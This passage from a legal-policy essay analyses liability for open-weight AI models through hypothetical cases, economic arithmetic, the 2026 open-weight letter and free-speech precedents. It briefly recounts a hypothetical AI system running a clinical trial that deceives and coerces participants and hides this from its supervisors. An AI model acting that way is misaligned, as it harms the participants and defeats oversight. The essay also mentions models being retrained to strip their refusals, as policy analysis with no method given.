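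The customer still has to prove a defect, although the court must presume one if it regards the advice as an obvious malfunction. The Institute points out that national law governs cases where software causes harm only by prompting the victim to act. Some European courts may therefore be more likely than others to rule in her favour, and any court may reduce her damages if she was at fault.

In the US, strict product liability probably applies, though courts haven't resolved whether AI models are products. Recent cases favour her. Stan (2026) reports in *The lawsuits that could give AI its Big Tobacco moment* that Character.AI has settled and that courts have refused to shield chatbots under Section 230, the federal law that protects websites from liability for what their users post. A Los Angeles jury has also found Meta and YouTube liable for the design of their platforms. But the Institute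 notes that many such cases settle, which compensates the victims but leaves the law uncertain.

### Case 3: an attack on a hospital

A foreign AI company makes its money by selling hosted access to its models and gives away the weights of one to attract customers. A stranger retrains a copy so it no longer refuses harmful requests, then uses it to disable a hospital's network. Six patients die, and courts would award $1 million for each death. The hospital also loses $40 million in revenue. Nobody finds the attacker or the attacker's computer.

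The exemption probably doesn't protect this developer, because it published the weights for business reasons. Even so, the families can't show which model the attacker used, or even that the attacker used one, so any claim against the developer fails, whether it relies on strict liability or negligence.

Suppose the police later seize a server that holds the altered model and a record of the attack. The developer will say its model was safe until the stranger changed it. The Directive normally excuses manufacturers for defects that arise after release, but not if the defect comes from a substantial modification within the manufacturer's control. Article 4 defines control to include modifications by others that the manufacturer "authorises or consents to". An open licence expressly allows anyone to modify the model, so on a literal reading the developer authorised this modification. A court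 might well disagree, because general permission to change a model isn't permission to make it dangerous, and some licences forbid harmful uses. No court has decided the point. If courts adopted the literal reading, commercial publishers of weights could be strictly liable for what strangers do to their models.

The families could argue instead that the model was defective from the start because its refusals were so easy to remove. The developer couldn't reply that the defect was impossible to discover, since everyone in the field knows about it. But nobody yet knows how to make refusals that survive retraining, and a court may doubt that the public is entitled to expect them. Lawyers also dispute whether European courts may weigh a product's benefits against its risks when deciding whether it is defective. If courts may do so, the model's usefulness to everyone else counts in the developer's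 favour.

In the US, the developer's commercial motive makes a product liability claim arguable. A negligence claim would depend heavily on whether the court compared the developer to the laboratory in the anthrax case or to a gun shop. If either claim succeeded, the families would then have to collect from a company abroad.

They may have a better chance against the hospital or its software supplier. In the EU, the supplier could be strictly liable if the software's security was defective, and the hospital could be liable if it neglected its own defences. Under the Directive, national law determines whether relatives can claim for their own losses.

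The hospital will probably not recover its $40 million from anyone, because it is an organisation and its loss is purely financial. It would have a better argument if the attack had destroyed its servers, because the lost revenue would then result from damage to its property. It is less clear whether scrambled data counts as damaged property. Otherwise the hospital depends on its own insurance.

### Case 4: a disaster and a group with $2 million

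A group of volunteers with $2 million in donations publishes a model for free. During testing, one volunteer found that the model would help someone plan an attack on a crowd and warned the others, who ignored the warning. A man uses the unaltered model to plan an attack on an underground railway. The attack kills him and 400 other people. His computer contains the model and his conversations with it. At $1 million for each victim's death, the damages come to $400 million.

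The group is not strictly liable in the EU, and almost certainly not in the US. The negligence claim is unusually strong because the families can identify the model and the group's messages show that it knew of the danger. The main legal risk is that an American court might find no duty of care because the liability would be so large.

If the families win, the group's money covers 0.5% of the damages, or $5,000 for each family before legal costs. The volunteers who ignored the warning might be personally liable, but their homes and savings would add little. A 1997 US federal law also protects unpaid volunteers at nonprofits from claims for ordinary carelessness, though not for gross negligence. EU countries must run compensation schemes for victims of violent crime, and US states have similar ones, but these usually pay much less than a court would award.

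| | 1. Home user | 2. App customer | 3. Hospital attack | 4. Railway attack |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| **Strict liability, EU** | No | Probably, against the app company | Not while the model is unknown; otherwise unsettled | No |
| **Strict liability, US** | Almost certainly not | Probably, though product status is unsettled | Not while the model is unknown; otherwise arguable | Almost certainly not |
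| **Negligence, EU (Germany)** | Possible, but she may have to prove gross negligence | Possible, against either the company or the nonprofit | Not against the developer while the model is unknown | Likely |
| **Negligence, US** | Possible, unless the court enforces the disclaimer | Possible, against either the company or the nonprofit | Not against the developer while the model is unknown | Likely, unless the court finds no duty |
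| **Can the victims identify the model?** | Yes | Yes | No | Yes |
| **Who could pay?** | The nonprofit | The app company | Perhaps the hospital or its software supplier | The group, up to $2 million |
| **Losses left if the best claim succeeds** | None | None | The hospital's $40 million | $398 million |

### The same cases without the exemption

EU and US lawmakers would fully remove the exemption if they made every original developer strictly liable for defects in its published models, whatever its motive.

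The home user would gain the most from removing the exemption. If the nonprofit had tested its model properly and the model still gave her that advice, she would get nothing under present law, but could recover $3 million without the exemption. The exemption itself creates this gap, which covers injuries from a defective model whose noncommercial developer was careful, or whose carelessness the victim can't prove. In Europe, the licence and the rule on gifts would no longer be obstacles to her claim, and the court would help her with evidence. An American victim would gain less, because US product liability is already close to negligence.

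She could still lose. Andrew Tettenborn, a professor in Swansea, told Bertuzzi that proving a defect is hard enough with a normal product, let alone with a program that learns by itself. The nonprofit might say that it offered a research tool for programmers, and that the public expects less safety from such a tool than from a finished app. It could still argue that she caused her own injury.

The app customer gains only a second defendant, whom she doesn't need while the company can pay. If the company were bankrupt, though, the nonprofit's strict liability could be worth the full $3 million to her. The change matters more to the nonprofit, because the company could now try to recover from the nonprofit what it paid her. If the nonprofit qualified as a small software company, it could perhaps rule out such a claim in its licence.

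Nothing changes for the hospital's patients, because the developer's release was probably commercial already and the families still can't identify the model. The attacker is liable under any rule, but nobody can find them.

The railway victims' families wouldn't get more money either, because the group would still have only $2 million. The new claim might be harder to win than the negligence claim. The families would have to show that the model was defective, and the Directive's presumption for obvious malfunctions does not extend to criminal uses. In negligence, they can rely on the ignored warning.

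The losses in the four cases add up to $452 million. Removing the exemption could change the outcome of the home user's $3 million claim. Insolvency prevents recovery of $398 million. In the hospital case, missing proof blocks the $6 million for the deaths, and even with proof, the developer's location would be an obstacle. The limits on claims for financial loss block the hospital's $40 million.

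These proportions come from invented figures, and different facts would change them greatly. If the railway group had a billion-dollar endowment and had tested its model carefully, the negligence claim would probably fail, even though the group could afford to pay damages. Removing the exemption could then be worth up to $400 million, provided the court found the model defective. The exemption reduces compensation most when a noncommercial developer is rich and nobody can prove that it was careless.

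### If the developers had kept the weights

If each developer had instead run its model on its own servers and published nothing, the nonprofit would not automatically be strictly liable. If it offered a free chatbot on its website without commercial aims, it still would not have placed a product on the market. But it would receive its users' conversations, and if it trained its next model on them, it might be supplying software in exchange for personal data, which would make it strictly liable. A publisher of weights doesn't run this risk with downloaded copies, because it never sees what people type into them.

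The home user would have a stronger negligence claim, because she could blame the nonprofit for failing to notice the conversations, correct the model or suspend her account during those weeks. People already bring such claims. In August 2026, Axios counted a dozen lawsuits alleging that ChatGPT contributed to deaths, mental distress or a public nuisance. It would be only slightly easier for her to prove which model she used, since her own computer already shows that.

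A closed model might have helped the app customer mainly by preventing her injury. After an earlier complaint, the nonprofit could have corrected the model for every app at once or cut off the company's access. If the nonprofit charged the company for access, she would also have two strictly liable defendants in the EU.

The hospital case changes the most. The stranger could not have retrained the model privately. Some developers let customers retrain closed models through their servers, and Ramakrishnan warns that this can also remove safeguards. But the developer then has a chance to notice and intervene. If the attack went ahead anyway, the developer's logs might show which account was responsible. That could give the families the proof they lacked and perhaps a lead on the attacker, although criminals use false names and stolen accounts. A foreign company that sold subscriptions in the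 victims' country would also find it harder to dispute the local courts' jurisdiction.

The families would still have to show that the developer owed them a duty. Law360's *OpenAI Says ChatGPT Not Liable For FSU Shooter's Crimes* describes a suit alleging that ChatGPT encouraged the mass shooting at Florida State University in April 2025. OpenAI has asked a federal court to dismiss the suit, arguing that it could not have known what the gunman planned and had no duty to warn anyone. A publisher of weights could argue more convincingly that it could not have known a user's plans. The hospital's lost revenue would be as hard to recover as before.

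In the railway case, the group might have seen the man's conversations in time to alert the police. If it had missed them, the 400 families would still share $2 million.

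## Deterring dangerous releases and preserving open development

Liability also affects what developers do before anyone gets hurt. A developer that expects to pay damages if its model is used in an attack may test the model more thoroughly, delay publication or keep the weights private. An exemption from liability weakens that incentive, but it also protects useful releases that the fear of lawsuits would prevent.

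### A release decision in numbers

In an example with invented figures, a developer would gain $20 million from publishing a model's weights because the release would attract customers to its paid services. Hospitals, researchers and others who use the model for free would gain $60 million. There is also a small chance that an attacker would use the model to do $10 billion of damage.

At a 1% risk, the expected harm is 1% × $10 billion = $100 million. That is more than the total benefit of $80 million, so the release does more harm than good. At a 0.5% risk, the expected harm is $50 million, and the release leaves people $30 million better off overall.

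Here, full strict liability means that victims can always prove their claims and the developer can always pay. The developer then weighs the whole expected harm against its own $20 million benefit and ignores the $60 million benefit to others. It therefore doesn't publish at either risk level, which is the right decision at 1% but the wrong one at 0.5%.

Negligence law produces the right result in both cases if the court weighs the risks of publishing against all the benefits. The court would find the release careless at 1% and reasonable at 0.5%, so a developer that expected this would publish only the safer model. If the court checks only whether the developer ran the usual tests, a developer that ran them can publish either model. Ramakrishnan expects courts to weigh the risks against all the benefits, but Weil doubts they will.

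| | 1% risk | 0.5% risk |
|---|---|---|
| Gain to the developer | $20 million | $20 million |
| Gain to others | $60 million | $60 million |
| Expected harm | $100 million | $50 million |
| Net effect | $20 million loss | $30 million gain |
| Full strict liability | No release | No release |
| Negligence, if the court judges the release itself | No release | Release |
| Negligence, if the court checks only the usual precautions | Release | Release |
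| No liability | Release | Release |

A court can apply the right legal test and still reach the wrong result. If the developer thinks a jury is more than 40% likely to hold it liable for the safer release, its expected liability exceeds $20 million and it won't publish the model.

### Weil's case for strict liability

Weil (2024), in *Tort Law Should Be the Centerpiece of AI Governance*, notes that developers do not bear most of the risks they create. The standard remedy is to make them pay. A government can tax greenhouse gases by the ton because it can roughly estimate the damage each ton does. Nobody can calculate a similar tax on AI models in advance, but harm may be traceable to a particular system afterward, so Weil would charge the developer then.

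Strict liability would also reward developers for inventing better safety methods, whereas under negligence, courts mostly consider whether developers used established ones. This advantage matters for published weights because no established method keeps a model's refusals in place after someone retrains it.

Shavell's *Strict Liability versus Negligence* sets out a further economic reason to prefer strict liability, which applies to accidents in general. Negligence makes people careful, but it does little to limit how often they do something dangerous. Under a negligence rule, a developer could publish twenty variants of a model, all properly tested, and a court might never consider whether the public needed so many.

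Weil regards exempting developers from liability as a badly targeted subsidy. In the example, the exemption is worth $50 million to the developer of the safer model and $100 million to the developer of the more dangerous one.

The usual objection to strict liability is that it would hold back innovation. Weil, in *Your AI Breaks It?*, replies that if the benefits of AI exceed the risks, developers and their customers should be willing to continue at about the same pace, with customers paying higher prices. This reply works much better for a company selling access to a model than for a publisher of free weights, because the publisher has no customers to charge more.

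### Benefits to other people

Ramakrishnan's main objection is that strict liability makes developers pay for all the harm they cause, although they receive only part of the benefit. The problem is worst for noncommercial developers. Suppose a university would gain only $1 million from publishing the same model, mostly in reputation, while others would gain $79 million. If the university were liable for all the harm and able to pay, it would not publish at any risk above 0.01%, even though the expected benefits to everyone would exceed the expected harm at any risk below 0.8%.

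Strict liability could also make models less useful. Ramakrishnan gives the example of a developer deciding how its model should answer questions about safe and unsafe doses of a common medicine. If the developer must pay whenever someone uses the answer to harm themselves, it has a reason to make the model refuse far too often. A developer that wants to publish its weights can't rely on refusals, because users can remove them, so it would have to leave the knowledge out of training or keep the weights private.

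In *The Mistaken Restriction of Strict Liability to Uncommon Activities*, Shavell (2019) argues that the best response in principle is to combine strict liability with subsidies for activities that benefit others. Weil makes the same argument for AI, proposing grants, tax credits and prizes.

In the example, the government could pay the developer $60 million for publishing. The developer would gain $80 million in total and would publish at a 0.5% risk but not at 1%. The government wouldn't need an exact estimate, because any payment between $30 million and $80 million gives the right result in both cases. But the payment has to depend on publication, because a grant for training the model, which the developer keeps either way, would not change its decision.

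Ramakrishnan doubts that a government could run such a scheme for a technology with so many unpredictable uses. Even a generously subsidised developer would have a reason to suppress any ability that might lead to a lawsuit, unless the subsidy rewarded that ability specifically. Weil points out that Congress already spends billions on broadly similar subsidies, but accepts that people can reasonably dispute how well it targets them.

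Judging by the numbers, a rough subsidy could work for the decision to publish a model, but not for the many smaller decisions about what the model can do. Courts cannot order the government to pay such a subsidy. Until a legislature provides one, a judge who imposes strict liability on developers that can pay damages will stop some worthwhile releases.

### Developers that could not pay

The developer considered so far could pay $10 billion, but few noncommercial publishers could. In *The Judgment Proof Problem*, Shavell (1986) analysed how people behave when they could cause more harm than they can pay for. Shavell (2005) explains that such people engage in dangerous activities too often and take too little care.

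Suppose the developer has only $50 million in assets. At a 1% risk, its expected loss is $0.5 million, so it will publish to gain $20 million under either strict liability or negligence. Liability would deter the release only if the developer stood to lose at least $2 billion.

Liability might still persuade the developer to take cheap precautions. Suppose it could cut the risk from 1% to 0.5% by spending $400,000 on testing and on filtering dangerous material out of the training data. This would reduce expected harm to the public by $50 million and turn a harmful release into a beneficial one.

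Under strict liability, the developer remains liable after taking the precaution. It saves

(1% − 0.5%) × $50 million = $0.25 million,

which is less than the precaution costs, so it doesn't bother. Under negligence, the precaution makes the release reasonable and frees the developer from liability altogether. It saves

1% × $50 million = $0.5 million,

so the precaution is worth taking.

Negligence has this advantage only for developers with $40 million to $80 million. Richer ones would take the precaution under either rule, and poorer ones under neither. Shavell's similar general finding is that negligence works better than strict liability for developers that can't pay in full, but also fails if they have too little to lose.

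However, the later paper *On the Judgment Proof Problem* finds that strict liability can produce more care than negligence when precautions cost money rather than effort. A developer that goes bankrupt would have lost the money it spent on precautions anyway, so they effectively cost it slightly less than their price. In the example, this discount is only $2,000, far too little to change the result. Dari-Mattiacci and Mangan's *Upgrading the Theory of Tort Law Failures* also finds that negligence may lead to less care.

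Proof of causation is a bigger problem for the example. A developer that skipped the precaution can argue that the attack might have happened anyway. Since the precaution would only have halved the risk, there is an even chance that this is true, and victims ordinarily have to show that carelessness more likely than not caused the harm. If courts apply that test strictly, the careless developer pays nothing, and negligence law gives it no reason to spend the $0.4 million. The incentive depends on courts being lenient about causation, as in *Zuchowicz*, the overdose case.

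Ramakrishnan uses larger numbers to argue for negligence. A hypothetical developer with $5 billion in assets could cause a $200 billion catastrophe. The risk of that catastrophe is 2% without precautions, and the developer can choose among three safety regimes. The last two columns below follow from those figures and count only what the developer stands to lose.

| Safety regime | Cost | Remaining risk | Developer's expected loss | Cost plus expected loss |
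|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | $0 | 2% | $100 million | $100 million |
| Basic | $10 million | 1% | $50 million | $60 million |
| Advanced | $50 million | 0.5% | $25 million | $75 million |
| Comprehensive | $200 million | 0.1% | $5 million | $205 million |

Under strict liability, the developer chooses the basic regime because its total cost to the developer is lowest. Ramakrishnan says negligence gives the developer a significant incentive to adopt the advanced and comprehensive regimes, but the arithmetic supports this only for the advanced one. If a court would accept the advanced regime as reasonable care, the developer spends $50 million and owes no damages, which is better than the $60 million total for the basic regime. If the court demands the comprehensive regime, the developer would rather stay with the basic one and risk bankruptcy. Negligence can therefore improve the outcome,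 but it doesn't lead the developer to choose the comprehensive regime, which would be by far the best for the public.

Developers care about more than damages. Under negligence, a company's lawyers can tell its leaders that good safety practices may save it from bankruptcy, an argument they can't make under strict liability. Ramakrishnan also cites research suggesting that bad publicity from lawsuits deters companies more than the payouts do. A nonprofit laboratory that depends on donors might be just as sensitive to bad publicity, but an anonymous modifier would not be.

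If developers had to hold $2 billion in assets or insurance before publishing a model, the developer in the example would take the 1% risk seriously. But like other insurance mandates, this requirement would shut out nearly every university.

### Punitive damages for near misses

Weil would address insolvency by making developers pay before a catastrophe happens. Courts would award punitive damages, on top of ordinary compensation, when a system causes a smaller harm that could easily have been much worse.

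In Weil's example, an AI system running a clinical trial can't find enough volunteers honestly, so it deceives and coerces people into taking part and hides this from its supervisors. The drug injures 100 participants, each of whom suffers a $100,000 loss. The court also finds that using the system created a 0.2% chance of a catastrophe costing $1 trillion. The expected cost of that risk is $2 billion, so each participant would receive another $20 million.

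This could work even against the developer with $50 million. If a near miss would cost it everything and it thinks one is at least 40% likely, it expects to lose $20 million or more, so the harmful release is no longer profitable. Since the catastrophe has a 1% chance, this requires about 40 near misses for each catastrophe. With only 10, the release would still be profitable, but the $0.4 million precaution would be well worth taking if it also halved the number of near misses.

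Weil acknowledges that the scheme fails if near misses are rare. This is a particular worry with deliberate misuse. An AI agent that behaves badly will probably do so in small ways first, but someone planning mass murder with a downloaded model may give no warning. If a small attack does occur, the victims still have to prove which model the attacker used.

American law would also have to change. Punitive damages normally require malice or recklessness, and the $20 million award is 200 times each participant's loss. In *State Farm v. Campbell* (2003), the US Supreme Court said that few punitive awards of more than nine times the compensation would be constitutional. Weil argues that state courts or legislatures could relax the recklessness requirement, but neither can override a constitutional limit. Courts would also have to estimate the chance of a disaster that never happened, although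 a jury that has seen how the system failed would know more than a regulator did before the release.

### How weak evidence can reward publication

Because a hosted model leaves logs and a downloaded one does not, Ramakrishnan points out, liability may encourage developers to release models in the more dangerous way. Suppose a rich developer is choosing between hosting a model and publishing its weights. If it hosts the model and monitors its customers, the risk of a $10 billion attack is 0.5%, and victims could prove which model was responsible 80% of the time. If it publishes the weights, the risk is 1%, but victims could prove their case only 10% of the time. Its expected liability under strict liability would be:

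- hosted: 0.5% × $10 billion × 80% = $40 million
- published: 1% × $10 billion × 10% = $10 million

Publishing doubles the expected harm and cuts the developer's expected liability by three quarters. Under negligence, a developer that hosts the model carefully owes nothing. If courts would consider publication careless, publishing adds $10 million of expected liability, so the developer now has an incentive to host. Ramakrishnan therefore thinks negligence handles this problem better, although it does not remove the advantage of leaving no evidence. If courts never question the decision to publish, negligence gives the careful developer no reason to host the model.

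Strict liability ignores a model's benefits to others, but victims' difficulty proving their claims can occasionally offset this. In the original example, the developer receives a quarter of the benefits. If victims could prove a quarter of their claims, it would also bear a quarter of the expected harm, so it would publish the model at a 0.5% risk but not at a 1% risk. Any success rate between 20% and 40% gives this result. A rate in that range would be luck, though, and it could easily be lower when attackers run models on their own computers. Below 20%, even a developer that could pay $10 billion would publish the model with the 1% risk.

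Liability can also discourage safety testing, because a developer's own results may give victims evidence that its model was capable of causing their injury and that the developer knew this. Although testing can also help a developer's defence, Ramakrishnan concludes that lawsuits alone are an inadequate safeguard and calls for regulation that requires developers to investigate risks before release.

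### Evidence on innovation

The best-known estimate of the value of open-source software comes from Manuel Hoffmann, Frank Nagle and Yanuo Zhou, in *The Value of Open Source Software* (2024). They calculated that rewriting the most widely used open-source programs once would cost about $4 billion. If every company that uses them had to write its own replacements, the total would be about $8.8 trillion.

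The gap between those two figures supports Ramakrishnan's objection because it shows how much people can benefit from a free program without paying its authors. But the study concerns ordinary software, most of which could never help anyone attack a hospital. It also measures what would be lost if all the software disappeared, whereas a liability rule for powerful AI models would leave nearly all of it unaffected.

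The evidence on how liability affects innovation is better. Alberto Galasso and Hong Luo studied American medical implants in *When Does Product Liability Risk Chill Innovation?* (2022). In the 1980s, Vitek sold jaw implants containing DuPont's Teflon. Many failed, Vitek went bankrupt, and patients sued DuPont, which had earned only a few cents from the material in each implant. DuPont won most of the cases but spent heavily defending them. DuPont and other large suppliers then stopped selling materials for permanent implants.

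Galasso and Luo compared implant patents with patents for other medical devices before and after the suits. New implant patents fell by about a third relative to the others. The suppliers' research on materials did not decline noticeably. In 1998, Congress passed a law protecting suppliers that had only provided materials that met the agreed specifications.

DuPont's position resembles that of a large company that publishes model weights. Both supply a general-purpose component to many businesses, earn little or nothing from each use, and are attractive targets for lawsuits when the business that used the component can't pay. The study suggests that the worst damage to innovation may be among the businesses that build on free models. It also suggests that legal costs alone might lead a developer to withdraw even if it expects to win, which a negligence standard would not prevent.

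However, DuPont could stop supplying implant makers and still sell Teflon to everyone else. A publisher of weights cannot keep its model from one risky group of users, so it might have to withdraw it from everyone. On the other hand, an app company that loses one free model can often switch to another, while an implant maker needs approved materials.

Liability can also encourage innovation. In *Tort Reform and Innovation* (2017), Galasso and Luo found that patents for medical devices fell when states limited the liability of doctors and hospitals. One explanation is that providers who fear lawsuits are more willing to pay for safer equipment. Similarly, a strictly liable developer might pay for research into safeguards that survive retraining.

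Liability may also deter useful products. Ramakrishnan says lawsuits probably drove some useful vaccines off the market, and cites research crediting the US compensation programme with reviving the industry by shielding manufacturers.

The evidence on AI developers is mostly anecdotal. After Adam Raine's family sued in August 2025, OpenAI introduced parental controls for ChatGPT in September. Character.AI, which also faced several suits, stopped under-18s from having open-ended conversations with its chatbots that November. Both companies stayed in business and made changes their critics had wanted, although publicity and pressure from regulators may have mattered as much as the suits. Both also host their models, so they could change them for every user. The revised Directive is too new to show how publishers of weights would respond to liability.

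Strict liability for every model could still do harm, and the implant study gives good reason to worry about its effect on large companies whose free models support many other businesses. The study is weaker evidence for exempting a model that could cause mass casualties, because the value of open software comes overwhelmingly from programs that pose no such danger.

### The 2026 open-weight letter and Anthropic's position

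Technology companies argued publicly about open weights in the summer of 2026. Axios' *Anthropic CEO Dario Amodei says he does not support open-weight AI ban* (2026) traces the dispute to the release of Kimi K3, a Chinese open-weight model that came close to the best American ones. Fortune (2026) reports that a coalition led by Nvidia and Microsoft published an open letter to policymakers on 24 July. The first version, Nvidia's *Open Weights and American AI Leadership* (2026), has 25 signatories. Microsoft's later version (2026) has more than 250, including Amazon, Google, Meta and OpenAI.

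The signatories argue that open weights increase competition, reduce costs and let businesses keep control of their own data. They accept that publication carries "real and distinct risks" and that modified versions are hard to trace. But they say defenders need models as capable as the attackers', and that outsiders can find and fix weaknesses only if they can examine a model. They warn that premature restrictions could "drive innovation overseas".

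The number of signatures shows how widely businesses use or hope to profit from open models, but it is weak evidence about the risk. Axios' *Big Tech lines up in support of open-weight AI* (2026) notes that Nvidia benefits from every model that creates demand for its chips. The letter also gives no estimate of how many attacks open models would prevent or enable.

The letter does not mention liability. Strict liability would not prohibit open weights, but in the numerical example it stops a beneficial release just as a ban would, if the developer can pay damages. The signatories do ask for "protections tied to real and demonstrated harms". Liability fits that description better than licensing does, because a developer pays only after someone has been hurt.

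Anthropic was the only leading AI laboratory that declined to sign, according to Axios' *Anthropic's lonely island* (2026). Anthropic says in a statement that it has never advocated a ban on open-weight models, and calls those without dangerous capabilities a public good. It wants mandatory safety testing for all sufficiently capable models, open or closed, with less capable ones exempt. Anthropic sells access to closed models, so it could gain from rules that burden open ones. Its chief executive, Dario Amodei, denies that this is the aim.

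Anthropic agrees with the letter about competition and customers' control, but not with its claim that wide access helps defenders. Amodei thinks wide access is at least as likely to help attackers, especially in biology. A capable model might let someone quickly turn a virus into a weapon using widely available materials, while developing and distributing a vaccine takes years. Amodei wants to settle the question by testing models before release.

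That statement does not discuss liability either, but Anthropic had taken a position on it in 2024, during the debate over a California bill on advanced AI. Weil recounts that the company told lawmakers to focus on "deterrence rather than pre-harm enforcement". Under its proposal, which was close to a negligence standard, a developer would share liability for a catastrophe if its safety plan fell short of best practice and that shortfall materially contributed to the harm. Weil objected that best practice may not be good enough when nobody knows how to make these systems safe. By 2026 Anthropic was also asking for compulsory testing, which could give courts better evidence of whether a release was reasonable.

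### Marginal risk

Defenders of open weights often argue that critics should consider only marginal risk, the risk a release adds beyond that from closed models and other existing tools. Sayash Kapoor, Rishi Bommasani and colleagues made this case in *On the Societal Impact of Open Foundation Models* (2024), and found that most earlier studies of misuse had not measured marginal risk.

The principle is sound and can change the result in the numerical example. Suppose the chance of an attack is 1% with the release and 0.8% without it, because attackers have other tools. The release then adds only 0.2 percentage points of risk, or $20 million of expected harm.

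The benefits need the same adjustment. If people can already download a similar model, this one may add only $10 million to what they have, not $60 million. The release is then worth

$20 million + $10 million − $20 million = $10 million.

Counting the full $60 million alongside only the added risk would make it look worth $60 million.

Even if a closed model has had the same abilities for months, a freely released model gives a considerable advantage to attackers whom the closed model's developer would have caught, because they can run a private copy. The advantage is smaller if the closed model's safeguards are poor.

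The comparison also changes with each release. The first developer to publish a model that can attack power grids may add a great deal of risk. The next can say that attackers already have such a model, even if both developers were equally careless. Liability based only on marginal risk would therefore fall mainly on whoever publishes a dangerous ability first. That may be sensible, since the first release changes what attackers can do. But a developer could avoid liability by waiting for a reckless competitor to publish first.

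Strict liability has the opposite fault, because a developer may have to pay for a whole attack if the attacker happens to use its model, even though most of the danger already existed. Courts could correct this by accepting the defence that the attacker would have used another model.

Whether a release helps defenders more than attackers probably depends on the field. Ramakrishnan quotes the US cybersecurity agency as saying in 2024 that security experts generally consider open security tools more useful to defenders. Hugging Face, for example, recently used GLM-5.2 to contain the breach of its systems. But AI can now find flaws much faster than many organisations can repair them, and Ramakrishnan regards the overall effect on cybersecurity as an open question. Anthropic's argument about the time needed for a vaccine seems stronger, because biology has no equivalent of a quick software update.

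### Whether releases would move abroad

If one country makes its developers liable, developers elsewhere may publish similar models. Suppose liability stops the release with a 1% risk, but a foreign developer may then publish an equivalent model. If one does, people at home would still gain $60 million from using it and face $100 million of expected harm, but the $20 million profit would go abroad. The country would be $40 million worse off than with no release, compared with $20 million worse off if its own developer had published. Stopping the domestic release therefore helps the country only if the chance of a foreign replacement is below 50%.

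That chance may be high for models of ordinary capability, since the leading open-weight developers are already Chinese and could be hard to sue. Strict liability in the US might mainly hold back American publishers such as Amazon. The chance is probably lower for a model well ahead of anything else available. Even a delay has some value, because defenders can use the extra months to repair their systems.

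Weil points out that a developer that moves abroad could still be liable where its models hurt people. A company that earns much of its revenue in Europe would gain little by publishing weights from Singapore unless it was willing to give up the European market.

Weil proposes treaties under which countries enforce each other's judgments, most importantly between the US and China, but admits that an agreement between those two may not be feasible. Anthropic believes the two governments could cooperate on a narrower problem, preventing AI-assisted biological weapons, since both would suffer from a pandemic. Anthropic also says safety testing would have to be global to be effective.

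Putting pressure on local businesses is a poor substitute. Europe can hold integrators strictly liable for the foreign models they build into their products, which gives them a reason to choose safer ones. But people planning attacks are unlikely to be legitimate businesses, as Anthropic notes in discussing a ban on American companies using Chinese models, and they would download the weights anyway.

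Liability cannot address some cross-border effects of releasing a model. Weil imagines that Meta publishes a model and Chinese laboratories learn enough from it to narrow the gap with the leading developers. OpenAI then rushes to release a system that injures someone. Meta contributed to the danger, but the victim could not plausibly sue Meta. Weil, who would otherwise rely mainly on liability, concludes that some direct regulation of open-source models may be warranted.

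## Free expression and the publication of model weights

A developer sued over a published model may argue that liability would violate its freedom of expression. In the United States, this defence rests on the First Amendment, which limits the government's power to restrict speech. The defence depends first on whether publishing weights is speech, which American courts have not settled. The closest precedents concern ordinary computer code.

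### The code cases

In the 1990s, the US restricted exports of encryption software because foreign armies and terrorists could use it to hide their messages. Daniel Bernstein, a doctoral student at Berkeley, had invented an encryption method called Snuffle and wanted to publish it as an academic paper and two programs. The State Department told him he needed a licence even for the paper, so he sued.

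Bernstein won in the Ninth Circuit, a federal appeals court, in *Bernstein v. United States Department of Justice* (1999). His programs were in source code, the text that programmers write and read. Other software must translate source code into object code, a string of ones and zeros, before a computer can use it. The court found that cryptographers use source code to express ideas precisely, much as mathematicians use equations. It rejected the government's argument that code loses free-speech protection because it can also control a machine.

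The ruling covered only source code as cryptographers use it. It is no longer binding, because the Ninth Circuit withdrew the opinion in September 1999 so that a larger panel could rehear the case, and that panel never decided it. Rozenshtein (2024), in *There Is No General First Amendment Right to Distribute Machine-Learning Model Weights*, notes that other courts still cite the opinion widely. Many people in Silicon Valley summarise it as "code is speech", which Rozenshtein considers a mistake because the court held only that something can be speech even though it is code.

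Peter Junger, a law professor in Ohio, wanted to post encryption programs on his course website. The government let him export a printed textbook chapter containing code but required a licence for an electronic version. The Sixth Circuit's *Junger v. Daley* (2000) held that the First Amendment protects source code because programmers use it to exchange ideas. The court compared code to a musical score, which most people also can't read. It sent the case back to a lower court without striking down the export rules, and said the government would have to show that the harms were real and that its rules would reduce them.

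Film studios sued Eric Corley, the publisher of a hacker magazine, for posting DeCSS, a program that unlocks copy-protected DVDs, on the magazine's website. In *Universal City Studios, Inc. v. Corley* (2001), the Second Circuit accepted that code can be speech but upheld an order to remove the program because the order targeted what the program did, not any idea it expressed. A court could therefore agree that model weights are speech and still rule against their publisher.

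### Whether weights express ideas

Rozenshtein argues that weights are mainly a working tool. A programmer can understand a short program by reading it, but a typical model has billions of weights, and even an expert can learn little from them without running the model or analysing it with other software. People publish weights mainly so that computers can run them, which makes weights more like object code than source code.

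Publishing weights lets other people learn about the model, but Rozenshtein argues that this doesn't make the weights speech. He uses an example from the legal scholar Orin Kerr. Handing someone a padlock may be the best way to explain how it works, but that doesn't make padlocks speech. If it did, nearly every object and action would be speech about itself. *Constitutional Law and AI Governance* (2025), a study of the legal risks of licensing AI models, also concludes that the First Amendment probably protects a model's algorithms but not its weights.

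Civil-liberties groups disagree, or at least want the government to be cautious. The Center for Democracy & Technology (2024) told the US government that it might have to tailor any rules on open models to satisfy the First Amendment. The Electronic Frontier Foundation (EFF), which represented Bernstein, applies the argument that "code is speech" to export controls on language models. An article in Lawfare goes further, arguing that language models have a clear claim to be "pure speech" because they are models of expressive activity.

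Barthold (2026), in *AI + 1A*, emphasises the developer's choices about what a model learns from, what goals it is trained towards and what it refuses to do. Barthold compares them to the editorial choices that the Supreme Court discussed in *Moody v. NetChoice* (2024), a case about how social media platforms select and arrange posts.

The "pure speech" argument is weak, because a model can learn from speech and produce text without anyone communicating through the file of weights. Barthold's argument is better, but it mostly concerns the answers that users see. The best argument for protecting weights comes from research. Scientists publish weights so that others can check their results and study how models work, and the Ninth Circuit paid close attention to how people in a field use code. A university that releases a small model alongside a paper about its inner workings has a reasonable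 claim to be communicating, and a much stronger one than a company that gives away a powerful hacking model to promote its cloud service.

Courts would also have to decide at what stage to consider a model's practical function. Rozenshtein would protect code only where its expressive function outweighs its functional role. In *Junger*, the Sixth Circuit considered function later, when judging whether the government had a good enough reason for its rule. Under that approach, weights with some expressive use would be protected, but a rule aimed at their dangerous abilities could still survive. The difference matters most for licences, which courts review especially strictly if they restrict speech. Vagle's *A First Amendment Approach to Regulating AI Model Weights* (2026) considers it unclear whether weights are speech, but recommends that any licensing system include First Amendment protections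 either way.

### Licences, bans and damages

A law can require permission before publication, forbid publication, or make the publisher pay for harm afterwards.

| Rule | If publishing weights is speech | If it is not speech |
|---|---|---|
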